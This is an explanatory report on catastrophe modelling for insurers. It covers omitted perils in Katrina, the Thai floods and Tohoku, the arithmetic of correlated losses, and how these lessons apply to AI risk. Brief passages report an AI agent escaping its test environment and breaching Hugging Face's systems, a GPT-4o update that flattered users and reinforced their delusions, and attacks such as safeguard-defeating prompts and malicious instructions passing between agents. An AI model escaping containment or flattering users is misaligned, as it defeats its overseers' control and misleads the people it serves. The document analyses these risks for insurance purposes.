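Estimates can go out of date even sooner. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median specialist did not expect that before 2030, but by the time the study came out in July 2025, testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. By the specialists'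 figures, the yearly chance had risen from about 1 in 330 to about 1 in 67, passing the 1-in-200 threshold that decides whether an insurer must hold capital for the event.

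## Perils and knock-on effects the models left out

Vendors have left some disasters, or large parts of them, out of their models. Insurers use the term non-modelled loss for insured loss from a peril, an effect or a type of cover that the model does not represent. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, vendors modelled hurricanes but not the failure of the levees around New Orleans. Before the 2011 floods in Thailand, they had no Thai flood model and no way to model the insurance that pays a manufacturer when its supplier shuts down. Before the Tohoku earthquake in Japan the same year, they modelled Japanese earthquakes, but none as large as that one.

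### Katrina's surge and the New Orleans levees

Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005 as a Category 3 hurricane, with sustained winds of 125 miles an hour. The standard scale at the time paired Category 3 with a storm surge (sea water pushed ashore by the storm) of 9 to 12 feet. In parts of Mississippi the surge passed 25 feet, according to Verisk's *Through the Eye of the Storm* (2025). *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats* (Ellingson, 2007), a presentation by an RMS employee, faulted the scale for leaving out the size of the storm and the inertia of the water. A wide storm moves more sea than a narrow one with the same peak wind. Katrina had also been a Category 5 the day before, so a lot of water was already moving toward the coast when the wind dropped. The levees gave way, and about 80% of New Orleans flooded.

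Jayanta Guin, AIR's research chief, said in Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005) that the firm's model included storm surge but left out inland flooding because most insurers did not cover it. That omission was reasonable as long as the levees held. Karen Clark later wrote in Carrier Management that the surge models of the time were inadequate and did not account for levee failures.

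On 2 September 2005, with New Orleans flooded after Hurricane Katrina, the three main vendors' loss estimates covered little besides wind: $9 billion to $17 billion from EQECAT, $12 billion to $26 billion from AIR, and $20 billion to $35 billion from RMS. Holborn (2005), a reinsurance broker, told actuaries that all three were low "because of non-modeled exposures". A week later RMS raised its estimate to between $40 billion and $60 billion and attributed $15 billion to $25 billion of that, about two-fifths, to the New Orleans flood (Claims Journal, 2005). Private insurers eventually paid $41.1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010). The federal flood programme paid another $16.1 billion, more than it had paid in total from 1968 to 2004.

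AIR's last estimate for Hurricane Katrina, posted on 28 September (AIR Worldwide 2005), was $26.1 billion including surge and flood, 36% below what private insurers paid. The firm had improvised the flood estimate. Boyko Dodov, its first flood modeller, was four months into the job when he traced the edge of the water by hand on aerial photographs and laid the outline over elevation maps to work out the depth. Verisk's retrospective puts the result within 5% of the industry's eventual figure, which is hard to reconcile with AIR's posted total.

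Boyd and Bannister (2025), in *20 years after Hurricane Katrina*, call the flooding of New Orleans "alarmingly foreseeable". Hurricane surges had flooded parts of the city in 1915, 1947 and 1965. In 2004 Hurricane Ivan came close to a direct hit, and FEMA's Hurricane Pam exercise simulated water coming over the levees and flooding the city. Clark adds that insurers had relied too much on one figure, the probable maximum loss. For many of them that figure came from somewhere else on the coast, so they did not notice how much they had at stake around the Gulf.

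Some of the losses came from buildings that the storm had barely damaged. Insurers were reporting large claims for business interruption (income lost while a business is closed) that did not fit the modelled damage, so Roger Grenier, who ran client services at AIR, and a colleague telephoned hotels to ask why. Many had stayed closed because the whole region was shut down. Ellingson called a disaster a "super cat" when such secondary effects make up a major part of the loss, and pointed out that they can become larger than the first event. In San Francisco in 1906, the fire did far more damage than the earthquake that started it. By 2008, RMS was trying to model the effects that push up the cost of the very largest disasters (Muir-Wood and Grossi, *The catastrophe modeling response to Hurricane Katrina*, 2008).

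### Thailand's factories and their customers

The Thai floods began in late July 2011 and lasted until mid-January 2012 in some places. Seven industrial estates north of Bangkok, containing more than 800 factories, were flooded with up to ten feet of water. Many stood on former rice fields, which are flood plains. Thailand made about a quarter of the world's hard disk drives, and their price nearly doubled, according to Swiss Re's *A decade on, learning from Thailand's devastating 2011 floods* (2021).

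Contingent business interruption cover spread the loss to insurers who covered no property in Thailand. It pays a company for profit lost because damage at a supplier or customer has stopped its own work. If a flood shuts a disk drive factory, for example, a computer maker in another country may run out of drives. A catastrophe model's exposure data includes the computer maker's own buildings, which are dry, so the modelled loss is zero even though the insurer owes months of lost profit. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party uses the Thai floods as its example of this gap. Analysts did study supply chains, but according to Sousounis (2012), a scientist at AIR, they usually modelled one supplier at a time as either fully open or fully shut, without assigning a probability. That method cannot represent hundreds of factories closing together, some for weeks and some for months.

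No vendor had a loss curve for the 2011 Thai floods, and estimates made afterwards rose as loss adjusters reached the industrial estates. Sousounis gives a range of $8 billion to $11 billion at the end of 2011 and $15 billion to $20 billion by April 2012. The final insured loss was $15 billion, out of $46 billion of economic damage. Lloyd's put its own share at £1.4 billion ($2.2 billion), about a seventh of the insured loss, according to Insurance Times' *Market remains 'well capitalised' despite catastrophe hits*. Premiums paid by Thai policyholders in the previous year were worth between a quarter and a half of the flood losses, whereas those paid by Japanese policyholders were worth more than three times the insured cost of the Tohoku earthquake.

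The Thai flood was not very rare. JBA Risk Management, a British flood specialist, released a Thai model immediately after it. The company's *Are you prepared for the next Thailand flood?* (2021) rates the direct damage as a 1-in-43-year loss, which has about an even chance of occurring in any 30-year period. Industry estimates that include business interruption range from 1-in-60 to 1-in-200 years, within the range that European capital rules require insurers to withstand.

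Thailand had serious floods on record before 2011, including one in 1995 that covered a larger area, but insurers did not regard the country as prone to catastrophe. It had counted as low-risk only a few years earlier, according to *Extreme events and insurance* (Courbage and Stahel, 2012), a collection from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank. Japanese manufacturers had also moved production there after the Tohoku earthquake, so part of the exposure was only months old when the 2011 floods hit.

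### Tohoku and the largest earthquake allowed

Seismologists had expected a large earthquake off north-east Japan. They had divided the Japan Trench, the undersea fault zone there, into segments with expected magnitudes of 6.8 to 8.3. According to AIR Worldwide's *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, they estimated a 98% chance that the segment where the Tohoku earthquake began would rupture at magnitude 7.4 or more. That segment ruptured on 11 March 2011, but neighbouring segments ruptured with it, and the resulting magnitude 9 earthquake released about eleven times the energy of an 8.3. Seismologists had allowed for joint ruptures only in two zones, where they had evidence of earlier ones. The Japanese government's model had a maximum magnitude of 8.5, according to Cotality's *10 Years Later the Great Tohoku Earthquake*.

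Commercial vendors' models did not include such an earthquake either. An upper limit on magnitude, like the bounds in Clark's 1986 hurricane program, gives every larger earthquake a yearly chance of exactly zero, however many years the modeller simulates.

The models also left out the tsunami that followed Japan's 2011 earthquake. Robert Muir-Wood, chief research officer at RMS, gave two reasons in PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Models Did Not Account for Japan Earthquake Tsunami Combo* (2011). Japan had spent heavily on sea walls, which people trusted, and modellers had concentrated on Tokyo Bay, where they did not expect a serious tsunami. The wave "came clear over the top" of the walls. Japan's last recorded tsunami on that scale was 1,100 years earlier.

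Once the earthquake had happened, vendors could enter its real magnitude. In April 2011 EQECAT estimated insured losses of $12 billion to $25 billion and AIR $20 billion to $30 billion, both including the tsunami, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Modelers Reassess Quake Tsunami Risks After Japan Event* (2011). In Courbage and Stahel's collection, the reinsurer Munich Re puts the combined loss from that year's earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand at about $50 billion, so the Japanese loss may have finished near or above the top of both ranges. Cotality attributes only about 15% of the insured property damage to the tsunami, which suggests that leaving out an earthquake of that magnitude mattered more to insurers than leaving out the tsunami.

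Verisk's *Taking a Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* (2012) defends the models' record in 2011. Insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide came to $110 billion that year, only about a 1-in-15-year loss on the firm's global curve, and Verisk reports that no insurer became insolvent. The point about solvency is a good one, but the comparison with the curve is weaker because the total includes a Thai flood and a Japanese tsunami that the vendors had not modelled. A total can look unremarkable on a curve that omits the events that produced it. The worldwide figure also offered no reassurance to an insurer with most of its business in Thai factories.

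### Repairs after each disaster

Modellers have since filled each of these gaps. RMS added very large earthquakes to its Japanese catalogue, according to Artemis' *RMS updates Japan earthquake model with lessons from Tohoku*. AIR's Japanese model now includes tsunamis, and many hurricane models include the chance that the New Orleans levees fail. But Boyd and Bannister, who work for the broker Willis, say the models still leave out smaller defences elsewhere that are also vulnerable.

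Hurricane Helene exposed another gap in September 2024, when its worst flooding and landslides came far inland, including around Asheville in the mountains of North Carolina. According to the broker Jencap, quoted in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025), traditional models had focused on the coast and underestimated the potential for severe flooding inland. Vendors already sold American flood models by then, so the problem was more a lack of emphasis on inland flooding than a lack of models.

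Helene also left many homeowners to pay for flood damage themselves. They had no flood insurance because they lived outside the official flood zones, and insurers offered little of it because they found the risk to a single house hard to calculate. Clark called this a Catch-22, since insurers won't sell cover without a good model. Without policies there are also no claims, which modellers need to correct their damage curves. The gap can therefore last a long time without hurting any insurer.

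### Loadings, limits and scenarios

Insurers usually correct for a known omission with a loading, a percentage added to the modelled loss. For example, if an insurer's claims files show that it usually pays 10% more than the model predicts after a windstorm, because the model leaves out the cost of clearing debris, it multiplies the modelled loss by 1.1. This works well for omissions that turn up in every storm, because each storm provides a new measurement.

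Katrina shows how little such measurements help with a new kind of loss. The table gives the loading that would have raised the midpoint of each vendor's 2 September 2005 range to the final $41.1 billion. Part of the gap came from repair costs and poor property data, which later sections cover.

| Vendor | Estimate, mostly wind | Middle of range | Loading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQECAT | $9–17 billion | $13 billion | 216% |
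| AIR | $12–26 billion | $19 billion | 116% |
| RMS | $20–35 billion | $27.5 billion | 49% |

An insurer that calibrated its loading on storms in which the levees held could not have arrived at any of these numbers. The method fails completely for Thailand, where the modelled loss was zero, so any percentage loading would also be zero.

A single percentage loading also cannot correct the whole loss curve. In the four-event example from the first section, the loading needed to make up for omitting event D is 48% on the average annual loss, 0% on the 1-in-200 loss and 200% on the 1-in-250 loss. To choose among these, the insurer would have to know how likely D is and how much it would cost, and with that information it could add D to the catalogue.

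Omissions that look harmless one at a time can add up. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, roughly the rate suggested by one great tsunami in 1,100 years, hardly affects a 1-in-200 standard. But if a model omits ten such independent disasters, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 1 in 100.

Other remedies do not need a probability. After Katrina, insurers began to cap the total value they covered in vulnerable zones, which limits the loss whatever the cause. After the Thai floods, insurers in Thailand began to use sub-limits, which restrict what a policy pays for one cause. Insurers also run stress scenarios, which estimate what the company would pay in a specified disaster. Boyd and Bannister recommend starting from near misses, such as Hurricane Ivan, and asking how they could have gone worse, though they find that few insurers do this systematically.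 A scenario can reveal a dangerous concentration of policies, but it cannot show what to charge for them, and it covers only disasters that somebody thought of.

Insurers typically hold extra capital against risks they regard as unquantifiable, and modelling those risks can reduce the amount they hold, according to Insurance Day's *Non modelled loss and cat modelling*. This gives insurers an incentive to build good new models, but also to declare a risk quantified before it is.

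### A catalogue of AI disasters

A hurricane catalogue lists each storm's location, strength and annual probability. An AI catalogue would need to list which system fails or falls into the wrong hands, which businesses and people depend on it, how long the event lasts, what harm follows and how often to expect it. CyberCube, a vendor that models cyber catastrophes, published a first attempt at the catalogue's categories in 2026. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts AI losses into six event families and illustrates each with real cases.

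| Event family | What goes wrong | One of the examples | Cost given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a developer builds the system breaks the law | Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books in its training data | $1.5 billion settlement |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information | Deloitte delivered a report with invented citations to the Australian government | Part of a fee of about A$440,000 |
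| Automated decision failure | The system itself makes a bad decision | Air Canada's chatbot offered a refund that did not exist | The refund |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes physical harm | A driver using Tesla's Autopilot caused a fatal crash | $243 million jury award |
| Adversarial exploitation | People use AI to attack people or machines | Fraudsters faked a video call to staff at the engineering firm Arup | About $25.6 million |
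| Supply chain and dependency failure | A system that many businesses rely on fails or disappears | Anthropic's Fable 5 went off the market for several weeks in 2026 | None |

The framework gives no frequencies or loss sizes for future events, so it falls short of an event catalogue. It is meant to help insurers find which of their policies might pay out, and it does that well. The largest loss in the table is a copyright settlement, which is expensive but not what people mean by an AI catastrophe.

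Lawmakers have listed dangers that frontier AI developers must assess. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the risks of those same kinds of weapon, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people, and requires developers to look for other risks.

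Each list fills only some of the other's gaps. Suppose a faulty update to a popular AI model stops work at 100,000 companies and each loses $20,000 of business. The $2 billion total is lost income rather than property damage, and nobody has built a weapon, committed a crime or lost control of anything. SB 53's definition would probably exclude this loss. CyberCube's sixth family clearly includes it, but CyberCube has no family for loss of control.

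In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents with several of its own models. Laux and colleagues list the Hugging Face breach under automated decision failure, the same heading as the Air Canada refund. That grouping may be sensible for an insurer deciding which policy covers a loss, but it is a poor one for estimating the size of future losses, because refund claims provide no evidence of how severe a breach by an AI agent could be.

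Test environments and other safeguards pose the same problem as levees and sea walls. A modeller who assumes a defence will hold leaves everything behind it out of the catalogue. A modeller who allows for its failure, but treats that failure as unrelated to how dangerous the threat is, can still badly underestimate the risk. Suppose 1% of AI systems could escape their test environment and 1% could do catastrophic harm outside it. If the two are unrelated, one system in 10,000 could do both. If the same abilities lie behind both, the figure could be as high as one in 100. Katrina's surge was dangerous for the same reason that it broke the levees, and the most capable AI systems seem likely to be both the hardest to contain and the most harmful if they escape.

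AI has one advantage over hurricanes, because developers can run tests and discover a new kind of failure while the damage is still small, as happened in 2026. An insurer could treat each disclosure the way Boyd and Bannister want insurers to treat Ivan. Otherwise the prospects look worse for AI than for natural perils. In all three historical cases, modellers could have found evidence of what they left out in records of earlier floods in New Orleans and Thailand and of a tsunami 1,100 years before, but there is no archive of AI disasters to search.

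### Disasters that insurers already model

Insurers can reasonably answer some of this criticism by saying that they don't need to list every way AI might go wrong, because many of those failures lead to the same few disasters. An attack on the power grid causes a blackout, and a pathogen designed with AI's help causes an epidemic. Vendors already model cyberattacks and pandemics, and, as with terrorism, they can estimate the damage without knowing how often attacks will come. On this view, an insurer can keep its existing disaster scenarios and raise their annual probabilities a little.

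Reusing the epidemics and blackouts in existing catalogues would save a great deal of work in estimating damage, and for a blackout of ordinary size it is probably right. The yearly chance would still have to be estimated separately, and the record of past epidemics and blackouts is no guide to how much AI adds to it. The largest event in a catalogue may also be too small, as the Tohoku earthquake showed. The largest epidemic reflects what modellers think nature can do, and a designed pathogen might exceed it. The largest blackout may reflect a storm that passes and lets repairs begin, whereas an attacker could strike again during the repairs.

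The loss may also fall on a different insurer. When a storm cuts the power, businesses claim on their own property policies. If an AI system cuts it, they or their insurers may sue the developer or the company that deployed the system, and those defendants will claim on liability policies that no blackout model includes. As in the Thai case, the loss would fall under a type of cover that the modeller had not connected to the event.

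Some harms would not end in a familiar kind of disaster. If a widely used AI model gave slightly wrong medical or engineering advice for a year before anyone noticed, the result would be thousands of injuries and defects with no single date or location. An insurer could not use the nearest modelled disaster as a guide, because nothing in a catalogue of sudden events resembles this.

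## Losses that arrive together

The claims from a year of wrong AI advice would have a single cause, even though the injuries would look unrelated. Insurers call it accumulation when many policies are exposed to one cause, so that the policyholders claim together. Accumulation is dangerous because an insurer relies on most of its customers not claiming in the same year.

### The arithmetic of pooling

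Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of producing a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the policies are independent, meaning one claim makes no other more or less likely, good luck on some policies mostly offsets bad luck on others, and the 1-in-200 loss is only about $126 million. The insurer can cover the average by charging each customer $10,000, and it needs another $2,600 per customer to get through a 1-in-200 year.

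Now suppose the customers share a software supplier. The supplier fails in one year out of 100, and 30% of the customers claim that year. To keep the average at $100 million, the chance that a customer claims in any other year has to fall to about 0.7%. The insurer then pays about $70 million in 99 years out of 100 and about $3 billion in the other. The bad year has a 1% chance, which is above the 0.5% cut-off, so the 1-in-200 loss is now about $3 billion, 24 times as large as before.

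An insurer would probably not see this in its claims record. If it charged $100 million, it would keep about $30 million in each ordinary year and have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without the failure. Judging by its own figures, it would seem to be charging too much.

Selling more policies helps only if they are independent:

| Policies | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200 loss if independent | 1-in-200 loss with the shared supplier |
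|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $4 million | $30 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $126 million | $3.05 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $10.3 billion | $305 billion |

The independent pool's losses become more predictable as it grows, because random variation increases only with the square root of the number of policies. With the shared supplier, the 1-in-200 loss stays at about 30 times the average no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

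As with event D in the first section, the result depends on which side of the cut-off a rare event falls on. If the insurer believed that the supplier failed once in 250 years instead of once in 100, the 1-in-200 loss would drop to about $118 million, while the average stayed at $100 million. The $118 million is less than the fully independent pool needs, because there are fewer ordinary claims.

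### Fat tails, tail dependence and small correlations

Pooling can fail in other ways too. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) describes three features of disaster losses that make pooling fail, and tests for them in American insurance data.

A loss has a fat tail if its probability falls slowly as its size grows. Kousky and Cooke use a working definition in which the chance of a loss larger than x is kx^−α for large x, where k and α are constants. A loss ten times as large is 1,000 times rarer if α is 3, but only about 32 times rarer if α is 1.5. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the average of past losses never converges, and adding many independent losses together does not thin the tail. Infinite variance is an idealisation, because real losses cannot exceed the value of what there is to destroy. Kousky and Cooke added up claims from randomly chosen counties for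 1980 to 2006. Groups of ten counties were enough to thin the tail for crop insurance, but even groups of fifty were not enough for flood insurance.

A fat tail can come from the number of people exposed to a hazard rather than from the hazard's violence. Kousky and Cooke found a very fat tail in the number of deaths from natural disasters per county, but not in deaths as a share of each county's population. The worst totals came from disasters that struck crowded places. In AI, the equivalent of a crowded county would be a model that a third of businesses use.

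Tail dependence means that two losses tend to be extreme at the same time. Formally, it is the chance that one loss exceeds a high percentile given that the other does, as that percentile approaches 100. Losses that look nearly unrelated in ordinary years can still have tail dependence. In Florida, floods and wind damage can occur separately, but a severe hurricane brings both. Kousky and Cooke compared the state insurer's wind claims with federal flood claims by county and month from 2002 to 2006, and found that high values occurred together. A joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to two losses, cannot represent this pattern because it has zero tail dependence unless the losses are perfectly correlated.

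Small correlations are the hardest of the three to notice. Suppose an insurer adds up N risks, a rival adds up N others, and r is the average covariance between risks divided by their average variance. The correlation between the two totals is

Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r).

If the correlation between individual risks is 0.01, which looks negligible, the correlation between totals of 100 risks is 0.50, and between totals of 500 it is 0.83. Flood claims show the same pattern. Kousky and Cooke drew pairs of American counties at random and found an average correlation of 0.04, with 91% of the pairs statistically indistinguishable from zero. An insurer that tested its risks two at a time would have found almost no correlation. Yet the average rose to 0.23 between totals of 100 counties and to 0.71 between totals of 500. In a follow-up, *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (2010), Cooke, Kousky and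 Joe noted that tail dependence in the flood claims also seems to grow as counties are added together.

The 1-in-200 loss depends on more than the correlation between policies. In the shared-supplier example, that correlation is about 0.09 for any two policies. An insurer that measured it exactly but assumed total losses followed a bell curve would calculate a 1-in-200 loss of about $860 million, while the true figure is $3.05 billion.

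Kousky and Cooke argue that correlation between losses can make insurance cost more than customers will pay. In their example, an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim. A correlation of 0.1 between policies raises the money needed to cover claims in a 1-in-200 year from $1.26 million to $9.1 million. If customers had to supply all of it in one year, each would pay over nine times their average loss. Kousky and Cooke estimate that a homeowner with $20,000 of wealth would be willing to pay at most about twice their average loss.

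That calculation is too pessimistic, as Kousky and Cooke partly acknowledge, because insurers can raise capital from investors and charge customers only for its use. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year on that capital, the premium in Kousky and Cooke's example would be about 1.4 times the average loss, and the homeowner would still buy some cover. The pool with the shared supplier would have to charge about 2.5 times the average loss, and the homeowner would buy none.

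### September 11 across the lines of insurance

An insurer can also try to diversify by selling different kinds of cover. Before September 2001, an office tower, an airline's liability, a broker's staff and a concert would have looked like four separate risks. The attacks produced claims on all of them. Hartwig and Wilkinson (2011), in *Terrorism Risk*, divide the insured loss of $32.5 billion as follows:

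| Type of cover | Loss in billions of 2001 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | 11.0 | 33% |
| Property other than the World Trade Center | 6.0 | 19% |
| Liability other than aviation | 4.0 | 12% |
| World Trade Center property | 3.6 | 11% |
| Aviation liability | 3.5 | 11% |
| Workers' compensation | 1.8 | 6% |
| Life | 1.0 | 3% |
| Event cancellation | 1.0 | 3% |
| Aircraft | 0.5 | 2% |

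The World Trade Center buildings accounted for a ninth of the insured losses from the September 11 attacks. More than a third came from outside property and business interruption. The industry's standard count of catastrophe losses, which stood at $16.6 billion at an early stage, excluded that part by design. Verisk explained that the count left out liability, workers' compensation, aviation and life insurance. An insurer that added up its exposure one department at a time would have missed those losses too.

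Lynch's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* gives a larger total of around $40 billion, from an estimate Hartwig made a year after the attacks. The lower figure is probably better, since Hartwig later told the Senate, in *Reauthorizing TRIA* (2013), that claims came to $32.5 billion. Hartwig also said that workers' compensation had never had a catastrophe before, and that insurers had collected no premium for terrorism risk.

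The liability share would have been larger if Congress had not stepped in. Within two weeks it limited what the airlines could owe, and it set up a fund that paid $7 billion to victims and their families. Even so, American property and casualty insurers lost $7 billion in 2001, their first losing year since at least 1975, according to Lynch. (The courts later had to decide whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two, which the section on disputes covers.)

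### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the update supplied 21 fields of data to a program that expected 20. Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 clients, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, and that airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

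Some vendors of cyber models had simulated only malicious attacks, and none had simulated an outage quite like CrowdStrike's. Guy Carpenter based its figure on the closest events in the vendors' catalogues, adjusting them for CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the outage, and removing costs that an accident doesn't cause, such as ransom payments. Carrier Management (2024) reports Coalition's figure, and Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reports Parametrix's.

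| Estimate by | Loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | $270–960 million | Insured loss |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million–$1 billion | Insured loss |
| CyberCube | $400 million–$1.5 billion | Insured loss, including CrowdStrike's own policies |
| Parametrix | $540 million–$1.08 billion | Insured loss of Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1–3 billion | Economic loss, insured or not |

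Estimates of the insured losses run from $270 million to $1.5 billion, a more than fivefold range for an event that had already happened. A year later, in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*, people in cyber insurance said that the financial impact had been negligible and that the outage had been a "close call". Without a total, these accounts can't show which estimate was nearest, but they favour the lower ends of the ranges.

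The loss stayed low partly because most cyber policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period, typically four to twelve hours. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, and many customers repaired their machines before the waiting period ended. It also helped that the update went out just after midnight in New York. An expert quoted in Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike* said that countries such as Australia, where people were awake, felt the outage more. Guy Carpenter estimates that it affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

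A waiting period protects insurers much better against short outages than against long ones. Suppose 1,000 firms each lose $10,000 an hour, and their policies pay from the ninth hour. A seven-hour outage costs insurers nothing, a twelve-hour one costs $40 million, and a three-day one costs $640 million. The three-day outage lasts six times as long as the twelve-hour one and costs sixteen times as much. Losses from the CrowdStrike outage are therefore a poor guide to what insurers would pay for a fault that took a week to repair.

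CyberCube estimated that a loss of this size should occur every two to six years, but also that it could be the largest in the twenty-year history of cyber insurance. If the market had always been its current size, the chance of going twenty years without a loss expected every six years would have been less than 3%. Market growth explains some of the discrepancy, because the same outage ten years earlier would have hit far fewer policies. The rest may be because the model overestimates how often such events occur.

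Moderate failures that affect many companies at once have continued to occur. Guy Carpenter counted five between May 2023 and July 2024, called them "Kitty Cats", and calculated that together they could cost more than 10% of a year's cyber premiums. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted more than 70,000 organisations for up to 12 hours. The Casualty Actuarial Society reported that CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million, a fifteenfold range.

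### Many businesses, few AI models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other companies build products on. The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers. If the three had equal shares, each would account for about 27% of deployments, close to the 30% in the pooling example.

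Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly, and compares it to terrorism and pandemics. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks 26 AI-related insurance products and exclusions against 55 threats. It finds that none of the products publicly offers cover for one provider's failure hitting many insurers' customers at once.

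Some shared faults have already occurred, but none has caused a catastrophe so far. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Researchers also found a weakness that exposed customer data and affected every AI agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce.

Leung and colleagues argue that AI accumulation is harder to insure than a hurricane, because a hurricane has an outside trigger and a measurable strength, whereas a model can simply start behaving differently. They also call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of customers keeps growing, but insured losses cannot exceed the total of the policy limits. Even so, low limits cap only the size of each claim, not the number of claims. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million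 to $50 million per customer. If 10,000 customers each had a $25 million limit, insurers could owe up to $250 billion, and claims worth 1% of that would come to $2.5 billion.

Nobody has published a loss curve for such an event. Trout and colleagues ask vendors to build scenarios with 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses. Their headline example is a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, which could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers then withdrew cover. The example illustrates a mechanism, and they do not estimate its probability. They report that insurers currently rely on low limits and on exclusions for large outages at AI providers.

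The size of a shared loss depends most on the share of customers who would have a valid claim, since a customer can use a model that fails without suffering an insured loss. In the pooling example, a shared failure that produces claims from 30% of the pool gives a 1-in-200 loss of $3 billion. If only a tenth of the provider's customers claim, which is 3% of the pool, the loss is about $390 million, and if 1% of the pool claims, it is about $200 million. CrowdStrike was nearer the bottom of that range, which is some reason to doubt the most alarming versions of the argument. But CrowdStrike was an accident that everyone noticed at once. Guy Carpenter put the insured loss from a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system at $600 million to $2 billion, about twice its estimate for CrowdStrike.

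Losses can also arrive together when businesses use different AI providers. A single appeal court ruling that widened liability for AI mistakes would raise expected claims for every business that uses AI. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. AI agents acting for their owners could also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Probably no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full time.

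### What weakens the correlation

Two firms may use the same model for different things. A fault that makes the model invent drug interactions is dangerous in a hospital but irrelevant in a shipping office. Trout and colleagues add that each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways, and that most developers of AI products keep a backup with another provider.

Backups work well against outages. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market for several weeks in 2026, and CyberCube's list of AI losses gives no cost for the outage. Leung and colleagues write that their own argument would fail if a provider's breakdown caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence that this can happen, although nobody seems to have measured the losses. Backups do much less against wrong answers, because a business switches only when it knows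 something is wrong. Backups can also fail together. If one provider went down and its customers all moved to the other two within minutes, the extra demand could overload them.

Fast repair is the other defence. Developers rebuild much of their AI software every few months, so a hidden fault has less time to accumulate claims than asbestos did. But fast updates can also spread new faults. CrowdStrike's error arrived in an update it released quickly to keep up with attackers, and Guy Carpenter warned that slowing such updates would leave customers more exposed to attack.

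Some weaknesses affect many AI providers, so a customer with three suppliers would be no better protected against them than a customer with one. Trout and colleagues list prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, and flaws in the protocol that most agents use to connect to other software. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.

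### Shared software and cryptography

A powerful AI model can also endanger businesses that don't use AI, by finding flaws in software that nearly everyone shares. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Trout and colleagues. Anthropic gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

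Cryptography is a more widely shared dependency than any AI provider. Banks, shops, hospitals and cloud companies with no supplier in common may still rely on the same few algorithms to keep data secret and to check that software updates are genuine. An insurer could spread its customers across every AI model and cloud service and still have nearly all of them exposed if one algorithm were broken. The share of customers hit in the pooling example could then be far above 30%.

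Quick patches would not help much either, because replacing an algorithm means changing every system that uses it. The British National Cyber Security Centre's timetable for moving to algorithms designed to resist quantum computers runs to 2035. Smaller firms with old equipment will probably be among the last to switch.

But insurers can prepare before any attack. Replacements already exist, and insurers usually renew cyber policies every year. At each renewal they can ask how far along a customer's switch is, and charge more or limit cover if it is late, without knowing the probability of an attack.

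### Losses on the insurer's own investments

An insurer pays claims out of its investments, so it is in trouble if a catastrophe also reduces their value. AI companies account for about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT's launch, according to Trout and colleagues. An AI disaster that led governments to restrict the technology, or customers to abandon it, could therefore bring claims and a fall in share prices in the same month.

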